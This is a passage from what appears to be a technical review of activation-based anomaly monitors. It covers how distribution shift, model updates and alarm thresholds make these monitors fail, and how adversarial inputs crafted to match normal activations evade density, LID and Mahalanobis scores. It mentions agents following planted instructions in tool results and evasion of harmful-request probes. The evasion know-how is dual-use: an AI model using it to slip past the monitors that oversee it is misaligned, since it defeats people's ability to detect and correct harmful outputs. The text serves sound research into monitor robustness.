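Real features are correlated, but correlation alone doesn't prevent false alarms. The full Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations, so if the features are Gaussian and every variance and covariance rises by 10%, the false-alarm rate is still 69%. A monitor that scales each feature separately, like the one Naagarajan and Streif used on agents, is less sensitive to this change. If its thousand features come in a hundred groups of ten identical copies, it behaves as though it had a hundred features, and the rate is 17.6%.

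Real activations also vary more in length than Gaussian ones, which widens the usual spread of the scores. If the sum has a standard deviation of 200 instead of 45, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the same 10% rise gives a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

But real changes don't affect all directions equally. Suppose a new camera adds noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction. This hardly matters where the reference variance is 1, but where it is 0.001, the variance becomes eleven times as large. If 100 of the 1,000 directions have a reference variance that low, they alone double the average squared distance, and the monitor flags nearly everything. The 69% is therefore only an illustration, and the true rate could be much lower or higher.

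### When acceptable inputs change style

Full-spectrum benchmarks count images with a new appearance but a familiar label as normal. Yang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits. In the usual test, where only digits from the same collection count as normal, the Mahalanobis distance separated those digits from small pictures of clothing with an AUROC above 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.604 when they also counted postal digits and photographed house numbers as normal. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the share of clothing pictures accepted as normal rose from about 1% to 95%.

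This was a severe test, since more than three-quarters of the normal images came from the two new sources. The clothing images had not changed, but raising the threshold enough to accept the new digits made the monitor accept the clothing too.

Their chest X-ray test is closer to a real deployment. It counted X-rays from other hospitals as normal. A threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 99.7% of the CT scans and hand X-rays, even though the AUROC was 0.80. This can happen if most normal images had low anomaly scores but at least 5% scored higher than almost any CT scan or hand X-ray. Those high-scoring images presumably came from the unfamiliar hospitals.

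Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet, adding corrupted photographs, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near out-of-distribution images. Detectors that use the classifier's confidence instead of distance also got worse. For example, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for the detector that uses the highest class probability.

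Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, controlled for the possibility that the added images were further from the training data than the new classes were. They used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure each image's distance from the closest ImageNet image. They then grouped images by distance, dividing restyled images of familiar classes and ordinary photographs of new classes into 100 subsets each. At similar distances, recent detectors reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the change of class. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but greatly raised the anomaly score from ViM, a relative of the Mahalanobis distance.

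Style may therefore partly explain the good results on standard benchmarks. Yang and colleagues built a score using only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect lighting, contrast and texture. On the standard digits test, it was nearly perfect and outperformed every established detector they tried.

Language models show the same weakness. Chen and colleagues' cluster-based score dropped on unfamiliar harmless text. The poor results on the quirky-model science questions, where the right answers reversed, may be another example.

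### Whether a new scanner should raise an alarm

These benchmarks count it as an error when a detector flags a familiar object in an unfamiliar style, which is debatable. In the ImageNet test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% once the changed images were included, so the classifier misclassified many of the images that a detector "wrongly" flagged. Such flags are useful to an operator who wants to know when the classifier will fail. However, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that earlier work has consistently found that no modern detector predicts these failures better than the highest class probability does.

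Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that in medicine, detecting a label-preserving shift can be more useful than trying to tolerate it. Hospitals often have too little training data to make a model work on every machine, and a warning that the machine has changed may prevent a wrong diagnosis. They tested 24 detectors on three tasks. The label-preserving change was a different slide scanner in the histology task, smoke in the video in the surgery task, and a different MRI scanner or scan type in the brain-scan task.

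The table gives the AUROC for separating each group from the original data. "New content" covers near out-of-distribution images, such as other tumour types or surgical instruments. The multi-layer version is the 2018 method of Lee and colleagues, which fits its layer weights on examples of new content.

| Score | Histology: new scanner | Histology: new content | Surgery: smoke | Surgery: new content | Brain: new scanner or scan type | Brain: new content |
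|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.586 | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.765 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.580 | 0.616 | 0.341 | 0.554 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.651 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

On the brain scans, both single-layer scores would give the warning that Gutbrod and colleagues want. On histology slides they would mostly fail to give it, perhaps because the last hidden layer had discarded the scanner's traces. The nearest-neighbour score rated smoky surgical frames as *more* normal than clear ones. The network had learned to recognise instruments, and the smoke often appeared where there were no instruments.

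The more serious problem is that a new scanner and new content can produce similar scores. In the brain-scan task, no threshold avoided flagging a new scanner while still catching most of the new content. The multi-layer score was even more sensitive to a new slide scanner than to new tissue. It almost perfectly separated a group of slides that differed in species, cell type, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse on a group that differed only in cell type. An operator who gets an alarm from this monitor knows that something has changed, but has to find out what by other means.

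### Bad inputs inside the covered region

A monitor can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In the surgery task, videos of robotic instruments in pig operations produced activations that clustered near those of the "grasper", one of the known instruments. The classifier's confidence averaged 94% when it labelled these unfamiliar tools as graspers, compared with 79% for its predictions of real graspers. Neither confidence nor distance from the known classes would be much help in detecting these tools.

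The same thing happens with ordinary photographs. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) set a Mahalanobis detector's threshold to accept 95% of images from a 200-class photograph collection. The detector rejected every handwritten digit and every image of random noise, but accepted 92.3% of the photographs from a second collection and 67.3% of those from a third. Testing it only on digits and noise would not have revealed these errors.

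Ordinary image damage can make a detector miss a foreign image as well as flag a normal one. In the same study, every kind of blur and geometric distortion made at least some foreign photographs harder for detectors on a CIFAR-10 network to catch. Blur may do this by removing the details that would have produced unusual activations.

Newer scores have reduced this problem but not removed it. In *MahaVar*'s ImageNet comparison, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 19% on nature photographs but 76% on SSB-hard, a large set of classes similar to ImageNet's. The nearest-neighbour score had rates of 59% and 89% on the same two sets.

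A shift in the population can make these misses more common even if the score and threshold stay the same. If a support service starts to receive a new kind of fraudulent request, worded much like its legitimate ones, the monitor's miss rate will rise. Its false-alarm rate may not change, so tracking the number of alarms would not reveal the extra misses.

### When the model itself changes

Developers often change a model after release. They may *quantise* it (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory) or fine-tune it for a new task. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how such updates affect monitors that stay fixed. The study tested linear probes, not reference-set monitors, but it is still informative because both types read activations and depend on the model continuing to produce similar ones.

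Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. The model updates included several kinds of quantisation and two kinds of fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model. Each of the 2,520 comparisons tested one probe before and after one update.

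| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was detecting. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those on unsafe requests. Small drops in AUROC also came with larger drops in detection at strict thresholds. For the harmful-request probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

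The information had mostly survived the updates, since new probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Recovering half the loss counted as a repair, which is a fairly low standard, but the probes often recovered much more. The personal-information probes, which originally scored 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861.

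A reference-set monitor might well degrade more under the same updates. Movement at right angles to a probe's direction does not affect its score, while a Mahalanobis distance counts movement in every direction and gives the most weight to those in which the reference activations vary least. Even quantisation could matter, since rounding errors too small to disturb a probe may be large compared with the variance in those directions. Mapping the new activations onto the old ones would have to be accurate in all those directions to restore the distance. Duan did not test distance-based scores, so this remains a prediction.

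A reference-set monitor is simpler to repair, however. The developer can run the original reference examples through the updated model and store the new activations, which needs no labels and only one pass per example. The threshold then needs resetting in the same way. This procedure treats whatever the updated model does on those examples as normal, so if fine-tuning has introduced a fault that already affects them, the new reference set will include it. Someone should therefore check the updated model's answers on the reference examples before recording its activations.

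### From scores to alarms

Even without an update, a threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. Gao (2026) studied this with trained probes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, and most of the argument applies to any score. In one test, a Qwen2.5 7B agent used software tools whose results sometimes contained planted instructions. The probe used the agent's activations just after it read such a result to predict whether the agent would follow the instructions.

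One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. Gao then chose a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, and the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once. The probe scored most bad attempts above most safe ones, but a few safe attempts scored very high, and the threshold had to be above those.

At the looser setting the threshold failed in the opposite way, by letting through too many false alarms. Two monitors that should have raised them in at most 10% of cases did so in 18.7% (14 of 75) and 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the 100 cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 would have been less than 0.2%. Both sets used the same model and code, but the users' tasks were different, which may have been enough to cause the extra false alarms.

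Part of the difficulty is that Gao counts alarms per case, and each case contains ten attempts. If a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each safe attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Real scores within a case are correlated, so the true figure is usually lower, but it can't be below 5%. An operator who wants to limit interrupted tasks needs to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per task.

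The same arithmetic affects distance scores on medical images, because each slide has many places to check and one odd spot is enough to trigger an alarm. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a system that looks for tissue damage on whole microscope slides. Lowering the threshold to miss less damage led to too many false alarms per slide. Most were at the edges of the tissue or covered an area smaller than a single cell nucleus.

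A similar problem occurs in robot control. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, fitted linear monitors to a robot-control model whose camera view they had partly covered. The best monitor identified the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, which fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead of covering it. On undisturbed runs, its warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps, but it still gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run.

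A stricter limit on false alarms also requires more safe cases to set the threshold. Suppose an operator uses the highest score among m independent safe cases as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m scores fall below the 95th percentile of safe scores, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. Keeping that probability below 5% requires at least 59 cases. For a 10% false-alarm rate, 29 cases are enough. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 independent safe cases were available, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

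These are the minimum numbers of cases needed to set a threshold, and they don't measure how many bad inputs it will catch. They also hold only if future cases resemble the ones collected. If an operator's inputs are changing, 59 cases from last month may be less useful than 59 from this week.

### Longer inputs and conversations

Inputs can change in length as well as content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind studied this while building monitors for its Gemini models. These monitors are again probes, not density or nearest-neighbour monitors, so they matter here only as evidence of how a change in inputs affects a score computed from activations.

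The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were trained on short prompts and some conversations. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The harmless conversations discuss cybersecurity and are designed to resemble attacks. A probe scores each token and must combine those scores into one, and the table compares several ways of doing so.

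| Way of combining token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Learned weights, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
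| Highest ten-token window, with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The averaging probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks, but in a long prompt, a few harmful sentences barely change the average. Taking the highest moving average finds them, but a long harmless prompt has many more passages that could score high by chance. A reference-set monitor that reads a language model's activations must also either average distances or take the largest, so it probably has a similar trade-off.

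Two of the probes avoided the trade-off on long prompts. One was trained on long prompts, at 22 times the training cost, and the other used a better way of combining the scores. Both were trained on labelled attacks, so they could learn which features of a long prompt to ignore. A distance score could use harmless long prompts as its reference set, but harmless examples alone don't establish which differences from them indicate an attack.

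### What the remedies cost

The obvious response to false alarms is to add the new inputs to the reference set. This will remove some false alarms, but the monitor may also stop flagging bad inputs that lie near the new examples. For a nearest-neighbour score with a fixed k, adding reference points can reduce an input's distance to its k-th neighbour or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. At the same threshold, the monitor therefore flags only inputs that it would also have flagged with the smaller set.

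With a Mahalanobis distance, the effect can spread further. Suppose the reference data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 along some direction, and the developer adds acceptable inputs centred at +5 until they make up a tenth of the set. The mean moves to 0.5 and the variance rises to 3.25. The contribution of a bad input at −4, on the opposite side from the new data, to the squared distance falls from 16 to 6.2. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary training data, where outlying points can shrink the distance to out-of-distribution inputs. Fitting a separate mean and covariance for each source of data would limit the damage, but each source would then need enough examples to estimate them.

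Recalibration keeps the scoring method the same and raises the threshold until only 5% of the new acceptable inputs exceed it. In the example with 1,000 features, the threshold rises from 1,075 to 1,182 and the false-alarm rate falls from 69% to 5%. Before the shift, the monitor caught about 95% of bad inputs that differed from normal ones by four of the original standard deviations in each of ten features. After recalibration, it catches 92% of them if their variance has also risen by 10%. But if some users still send inputs like the old ones, it catches only 33% of the bad inputs among those. Recalibration is much safer when the whole population has shifted than when a new group has joined the old one.

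Another approach is to remove the effect of style from the score. Yang and colleagues' SEM score divides the estimated density of an image's activation by the density of its style, as measured in the first layer. On the chest X-rays, with other hospitals counted as normal, SEM reduced the share of CT scans and hand X-rays that passed from 99.7% to 8.4%. But an unfamiliar style is sometimes the best clue that an input doesn't belong. On the standard digits test, SEM passed 91% of photographs of textures, while the Mahalanobis distance passed less than 1%.

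Changing how the network is trained may offer a better trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on altered copies of the training images, which should discourage a network from relying on superficial details. With one such method, the AUROC of a score that compares activations with stored patterns rose from 0.612 to 0.697 on near images in the full-spectrum test and stayed at 0.83 on far images. The classifier also became about three percentage points more accurate. This approach helps with the kinds of change the developer thought to include, and it requires retraining the model, which a team that only runs the monitor may be unable to do.

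A developer can also refresh the reference set continually from live data, so that the monitor follows gradual change. But live data contain the inputs the monitor is meant to catch. If the system adds whatever passed the threshold, it adds every bad input the monitor missed, which makes similar ones look more normal next time.

Contamination affects some scores more than others. With k = 50 and a reference set of 50,000, fifty bad inputs of the same kind, or one reference example in a thousand, are enough to give the next such input a full set of close neighbours. The same fifty inputs would barely move a mean or a covariance, which fits Naagarajan and Streif's finding that their mean-based score tolerated a reference set in which 30% of the runs were failures. The nearest-neighbour score is therefore easier to contaminate than the Mahalanobis distance, but new examples change it only for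 nearby inputs, while they can change the Mahalanobis distance for inputs anywhere.

Adding only inputs that the monitor flagged and a person then cleared avoids most of this contamination. It directs reviewers' time to the false alarms that need fixing, and it never adds a bad input merely because the monitor missed it. However, it depends on reviewers recognising bad inputs, which is hard when they can't judge the model's answer. Refreshing the set from live traffic also creates a privacy risk, because the set would hold activations from users' inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that scoring methods that store training activations are open to attacks that extract private information.

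A fall in false alarms alone can't show whether any remedy was worthwhile, because a monitor that flagged nothing would have no false alarms. The developer also needs to run a fixed set of bad inputs through the monitor after every change. These inputs can only represent known failures, but if the monitor caught far fewer of them than before, that would at least show that the remedy had gone too far.

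## Altered images that density and dimensionality scores failed to catch

Retesting a monitor on known bad inputs shows little about how well it detects inputs altered to evade it. If a harmful alteration has to leave a trace in the activations, a better score should be able to find it, but otherwise an altered input can pass however carefully the monitor measures distance. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers first tested whether alterations have to leave a trace, using image classifiers that are very small by today's standards.

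### Photographs with another photograph's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs, a "source" and a "guide", and altered the source slightly so that its activations closely matched the guide's. No colour value changed by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is very hard to see. On 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network CaffeNet never gave the altered copy the source's label. It gave the guide's label 95% of the time, even though the method did not use labels.

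A monitor can still catch a misclassified image, because a class can cover a large region of activation space, much of it empty. But the altered copies were also among normal activations. In a late layer with 4,096 outputs, the average distance between copy and guide was 12% of the distance between source and guide. The copy was usually much closer to the guide than photographs of the guide's class are to their nearest neighbours.

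Sabour and colleagues also ranked photographs within each class by their average distance to their three nearest neighbours, a measure almost the same as a nearest-neighbour monitor's score. They excluded the guide from the copy's neighbours. In 71% of cases the copy and the guide still had the same three neighbours, and their ranks differed by a median of about six percentage points. In two further tests, one of which fitted a Gaussian to the activations around the guide, the copy also looked like an ordinary member of the group.

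This matters for any monitor that reads only that layer. Two inputs with identical activations get identical scores, whatever the formula, so a monitor could not flag the copy without also flagging the guide, which is an ordinary photograph. If the activations are only close, the formula does matter. For a k-th-neighbour score on unscaled activations, the triangle inequality gives

|r_k(x′) − r_k(g)| ≤ ‖f(x′) − f(g)‖

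where x′ is the altered copy and g is the guide. If the guide's k-th neighbour is 10 units away and the copy lies 1 unit from the guide, the copy's score must be between 9 and 11. A Mahalanobis distance can differ more, because it magnifies gaps in low-variance directions.

Such matches are possible because an image has far more adjustable numbers than a late activation. CaffeNet takes in 154,587 numbers and reduces them to 4,096 in a late layer, so many images must share nearly the same activation. Training does not seem to be the main cause. When Sabour and colleagues gave the network random orthonormal weights, the distance between the copies and their targets again fell to 12% or less of its original value. With ordinary random weights, it fell to 26% or less.

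Early layers were harder to match. Copies meant to match the guide in the second convolutional layer moved only about a third of the way towards it. The method also often failed on handwritten digits and other small images unless the changes were large enough to leave visible traces of the guide.

An altered copy that matches the guide in a late layer still resembles the source in earlier ones. A monitor that compared layers might detect this mismatch, but one that scores each layer separately could score every layer as normal, because the source and the guide are both ordinary photographs.

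Sabour and colleagues found that the activations of ordinary adversarial examples, made only to produce a wrong label, fitted poorly with those of their neighbours. A detector could therefore do well on these examples and still miss images made to imitate normal activations.

### Kernel density on photographs and on digits

Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial images do not arise naturally and so must lie off the surface that natural images occupy. A density score might miss an adversarial image very close to the wrong class, so they added a second signal, which measures how much the network's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

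Their results supported the assumption. The Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the estimated density of 98.4% of handwritten digits and 92.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tested ten detectors, including this one, with another version of their attack. On CIFAR-10, the altered image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, even though Carlini and Wagner had not yet tried to evade the detector.

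Suppose the threshold flags 5% of the original images. If an altered image has a higher density than its original, the monitor can flag it only if it also flags the original, so it can catch at most 5% of the images this way. Even if it also catches all of the 20% whose density fell, its detection rate is at most 25%, and may be much lower.

The two studies used different networks and made different kinds of change. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that alters few pixels, and their CIFAR-10 images were an average Euclidean distance of 2.70 from the originals. Carlini and Wagner kept the overall change small, and report an average distance of 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Smaller changes may disturb the density less. In Feinman and colleagues' own tests, density fell for 70% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack.

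Density can also rise because the monitor measures the original against its true class and the altered image against the wrong one. If the original is an unusual member of a loosely packed class, the altered image may score higher even if it is only slightly inside a denser class. Neither study tested how often this happens.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the density score caught altered images that were made without taking it into account. Carlini and Wagner could still evade it by designing images against the score, but the average change was 86% larger (3.81 rather than 2.05). People can begin to notice changes of that size, which helps a defender only if someone looks at the images. The evasion also needed little inside knowledge. Carlini and Wagner built their own density estimate from a separate 5% of the training data, which the defender had not used. Images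 that evaded this estimate also evaded the real monitor, without larger changes.

A density score can make evasion harder, but how much harder depends heavily on the data, as the contrast between photographs and digits shows. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the score works on digits because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's features. Earlier work found that a very similar classifier resists attack on MNIST.

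Some apparent successes on digits come from quirks of the dataset. Another of the ten detectors looked for unusual activity in the directions along which the pixels of normal images hardly vary. In MNIST, these directions mostly describe the image's border, which is nearly always black, and typical alterations left faint marks there. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10. Sabour and colleagues also struggled with digits. A monitor's success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that it will work on more varied data.

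Feinman and colleagues' second signal, the variation in the network's outputs, held up best. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. It relies on randomness in the network rather than distance from a reference set.

### High dimensionality was not a property of every attack

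Ma and colleagues expected local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to be high for altered images because the neighbours of these images come from several surfaces. LID seemed to detect altered images that density missed. On CIFAR-10 images altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack, their LID detector had an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.914 for kernel density. With a simple one-step attack, the figures were 0.824 and 0.649. A detector trained only on images from the one-step attack still scored between 0.823 and 0.933 on four other attacks, which suggested that very different attacks shared a geometric property.

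Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found altered images that lacked this property. They changed each colour value by at most 1.5% of its range to make the CIFAR-10 classifier get the images wrong with high confidence, and they ignored the LID detector when doing so. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the altered images and 98% of the unaltered ones, so it flagged altered images barely more often than unaltered ones.

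A small example suggests how a confident mistake might escape detection. Suppose four reference points lie on a straight line, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from one end. An input at that end has an estimated LID of 1.69. Moving the input 4 units away at right angles to the line makes the four distances much more alike and raises the estimate to 5.9. At 1 unit from the line, the estimate is 2.05. An altered image just across the boundary between two classes may resemble the input 4 units away, with no group of neighbours close by. One that has moved well into the wrong class may be more like the input 1 unit away.

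This also exposes a gap in the original argument. Ma and colleagues pointed out that an image would probably not be adversarial if nearly all its neighbours came from its original surface. But nearly all of them could instead come from the wrong class, and the neighbourhood would then look as simple as a normal image's.

However, how far an image moves past the boundary can't be the whole explanation. One attack in Ma and colleagues' tests kept altering each image long after the classifier had changed its answer. A detector trained on such images caught them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998 on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues found that the same kind of attack lowered the density of 98.8% of images. The attack doesn't account for where normal activations lie, so by continuing it may have pushed the images beyond the wrong class into a region with few or no normal activations.

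Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, systematically varied how confident the classifier was in its mistakes. Their confidence setting controls how far the wrong class's raw score should exceed the next-highest score. At zero, the classifier only just makes the mistake. They trained each detector on images from the same attack and setting used to test it, which gave the detector an advantage. The table shows the results for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

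| Confidence setting | Digits: AUROC | Digits: caught | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.892 | 58.6% | 0.991 | 89.2% |
| 10 | 0.860 | 53.8% | 0.939 | 65.4% |
| 20 | 0.786 | 36.8% | 0.832 | 43.2% |
| 30 | 0.778 | 31.5% | 0.829 | 43.3% |
| 40 | 0.819 | 48.9% | 0.829 | 40.4% |

The near-perfect CIFAR-10 result holds only for the least confident mistakes, the kind Ma and colleagues had tested. The AUROC stayed well above chance, but Lu and colleagues report no false-alarm rates alongside the shares of altered images caught, so it is hard to judge how useful the detector would still be in practice.

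Training a detector on all five settings together did not help, as it caught less than 45% of the images at every setting. Even at a setting of zero, the detector caught only 43% of the CIFAR-10 images from one version of a related attack.

Lu and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot inspect the monitored network, by making altered images with one network and giving them to another that the detector was monitoring. With the related attack at its highest confidence setting, about 68% of the altered digits both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, compared with about 19% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. The detector caught fewer than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, but the classifier still labelled most of them correctly, so many of the detector's misses were harmless.

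### When a failed attack proves little

Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector with an attack designed to lower the LID score as well as fool the classifier. When the detector used a single layer, the attack failed on every handwritten digit, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of house-number images. When the detector used every layer, the attack always failed. They concluded that targeting the score did not make detection harder.

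Athalye and colleagues interpreted the same result as a sign that the attack was weak. The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, so it could turn a photograph of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a truck, which the classifier would label a truck and the detector would usually pass. Every starting image therefore has successful alterations, and if such an attack almost never finds one, its search has got stuck.

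This is likely with scores based on neighbours, because a gradient only describes how the score responds to a change too small to alter the input's current neighbours. It gives no information about a better set of neighbours further away.

Suppose a monitor scores an input by its distance to the second-nearest reference point, and the reference points lie on a line at 0, 2, 10 and 10.1. An input at 4 has a score of 4. A search that only moves to lower scores will go left and stop at 1, where the score is 1. The score at 10 is only 0.1, but moving right from 4 first raises it to 5. If the threshold is 0.5, the search fails even though an input at 10 would pass. Real activations have many more dimensions, and the LID formula also depends on the ratios between distances, so the direction that looks best locally can be even more misleading.

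Researchers call this general problem gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a defence that hides meaningful gradients from an attacker. Athalye and colleagues found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, and got past six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

They also list three warning signs: a search that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single step, random guessing finds successful alterations that a gradient search missed, or allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful. If a test shows any of these signs, the attack's failure is weak evidence that the monitor works.

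The failure of Ma and colleagues' LID detector counts against the idea that high dimensionality is common to all adversarial images. It doesn't refute a security claim, because they presented LID as a way to study adversarial images, noted that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker, and left variations in attack confidence to future work. It also doesn't show how well a raw LID score would do with a threshold set from normal images alone, because they trained the detector partly on altered images.

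### A theorem about detection

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images and making the classifier itself robust are closely linked problems. Detection may have looked easier because a detector only has to reject an altered image, not label it correctly.

Suppose a system accepts an original image and labels it correctly, and that for every alteration up to size ε, it either flags the altered image or still labels it correctly. We can then build a classifier that correctly labels every alteration up to size ε/2. If the system accepts the altered image, we keep its label. If the system flags it, we search within ε/2 of it for an image the system accepts and use that image's label. At least one exists, since the original is in that range. Any image we find is at most ε from the original, so its label must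 be right.

The search would take far too long to be practical. But nobody knew how to make classifiers more robust by using more computation on each image, so Tramèr argues that people should be as sceptical of a claim about detection as of the equivalent claim about classification. For example, a detector that protects 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value implies that some classifier can label 90% correctly under changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%.

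Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, and later attacks had completely broken many of the 12. The theorem does not prove that robust detection is impossible. It also applies to small changes to inputs with a known right answer, so it does not show whether a distance score can detect unaltered inputs of a new kind.

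### From small image classifiers to language models

The argument about identical activations applies to any network. In a language model, if a harmful prompt produces the same activations as an acceptable one wherever the monitor reads them, the monitor can't separate the two, whatever score it uses. The image experiments can't show how easily someone could find such a prompt. Their density score also compared each image with examples of a single class, and a language model has no such classes.

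An attacker can also adjust pixels by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that this makes gradient-based search less effective on text, and report that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Matching another input's activations may therefore be harder with text than with photographs.

In other respects, an attacker seeking harmful help from a language model has more freedom than one altering a photograph, which must still look like the original. The attacker can rewrite the request completely or spread it over several messages. Evading the density score on digits took larger changes, which people could notice. Similar changes to a request may not hinder the attacker, because nobody has an original prompt to compare it with.

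*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that language-model research could repeat the earlier cycle, in which researchers proposed flawed defences and others later corrected the evaluations. This is more likely because text is hard to search over. If a gradient-based attack fails against a language-model monitor, the monitor may be robust, or the search may have got stuck, as it did with LID.

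## Worst-case tests of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, and attempts to harden them

The Mahalanobis distance presents fewer obstacles to an attacker than local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It changes smoothly as the activation moves because it doesn't depend on a changing set of neighbours, so a gradient search is less likely to get stuck. Nearest-neighbour scores are harder to search this way, but researchers later developed attacks that get around the problem. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores have both performed badly when researchers chose input changes to defeat them, and repairs have restored only part of the lost performance.

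### Meaningless images with a low distance

Lee and colleagues tested their own Mahalanobis detector in an appendix. They assumed an attacker who knows the class means and the covariance, and searched for images with the smallest possible distance to a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The search did not constrain how the images looked, and they came out resembling random noise, but the classifier still put them in the chosen class. One version of the test minimised the distance at the last hidden layer, and the other at the end of every block of the network. In both, the detector separated these images from real photographs better than the highest class probability, ODIN or LID did. Lee and colleagues concluded that the method was robust to such attacks.

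That conclusion is too strong. A detector that flags large distances should score an image with minimal distance as extremely normal. If the detector caught these images, either the search did not reach the minimum or another part of the detector made them detectable. The search minimised the plain distance, but the full detector also alters each image before scoring it. Lee and colleagues found this step very useful here, but they did not report a search that accounted for it.

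The test also didn't cover the most important kind of attacker, someone who wants a particular bad input to pass and so has little use for an image of noise.

### Changes of one step in 255

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) started from real photographs and tested a much stronger detector. The network was a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the out-of-distribution images were CIFAR-10 photographs. Before any attack, the Mahalanobis distance on this network separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.980, slightly above a human benchmark of about 0.96.

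Small changes moved images across the boundary in both directions. A photograph of a crab, which belongs to CIFAR-100, rose from a score of about 1,000, typical of normal images, to about 2,800, typical of foreign ones. A photograph of an aeroplane, which is foreign, fell from about 2,800 to about 600, below the score of a typical normal image. An attacker could use the first kind of change to flood an operator with false alarms and the second to get a bad input through.

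Fort altered 128 foreign images and left the normal ones unchanged. The table shows the result when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
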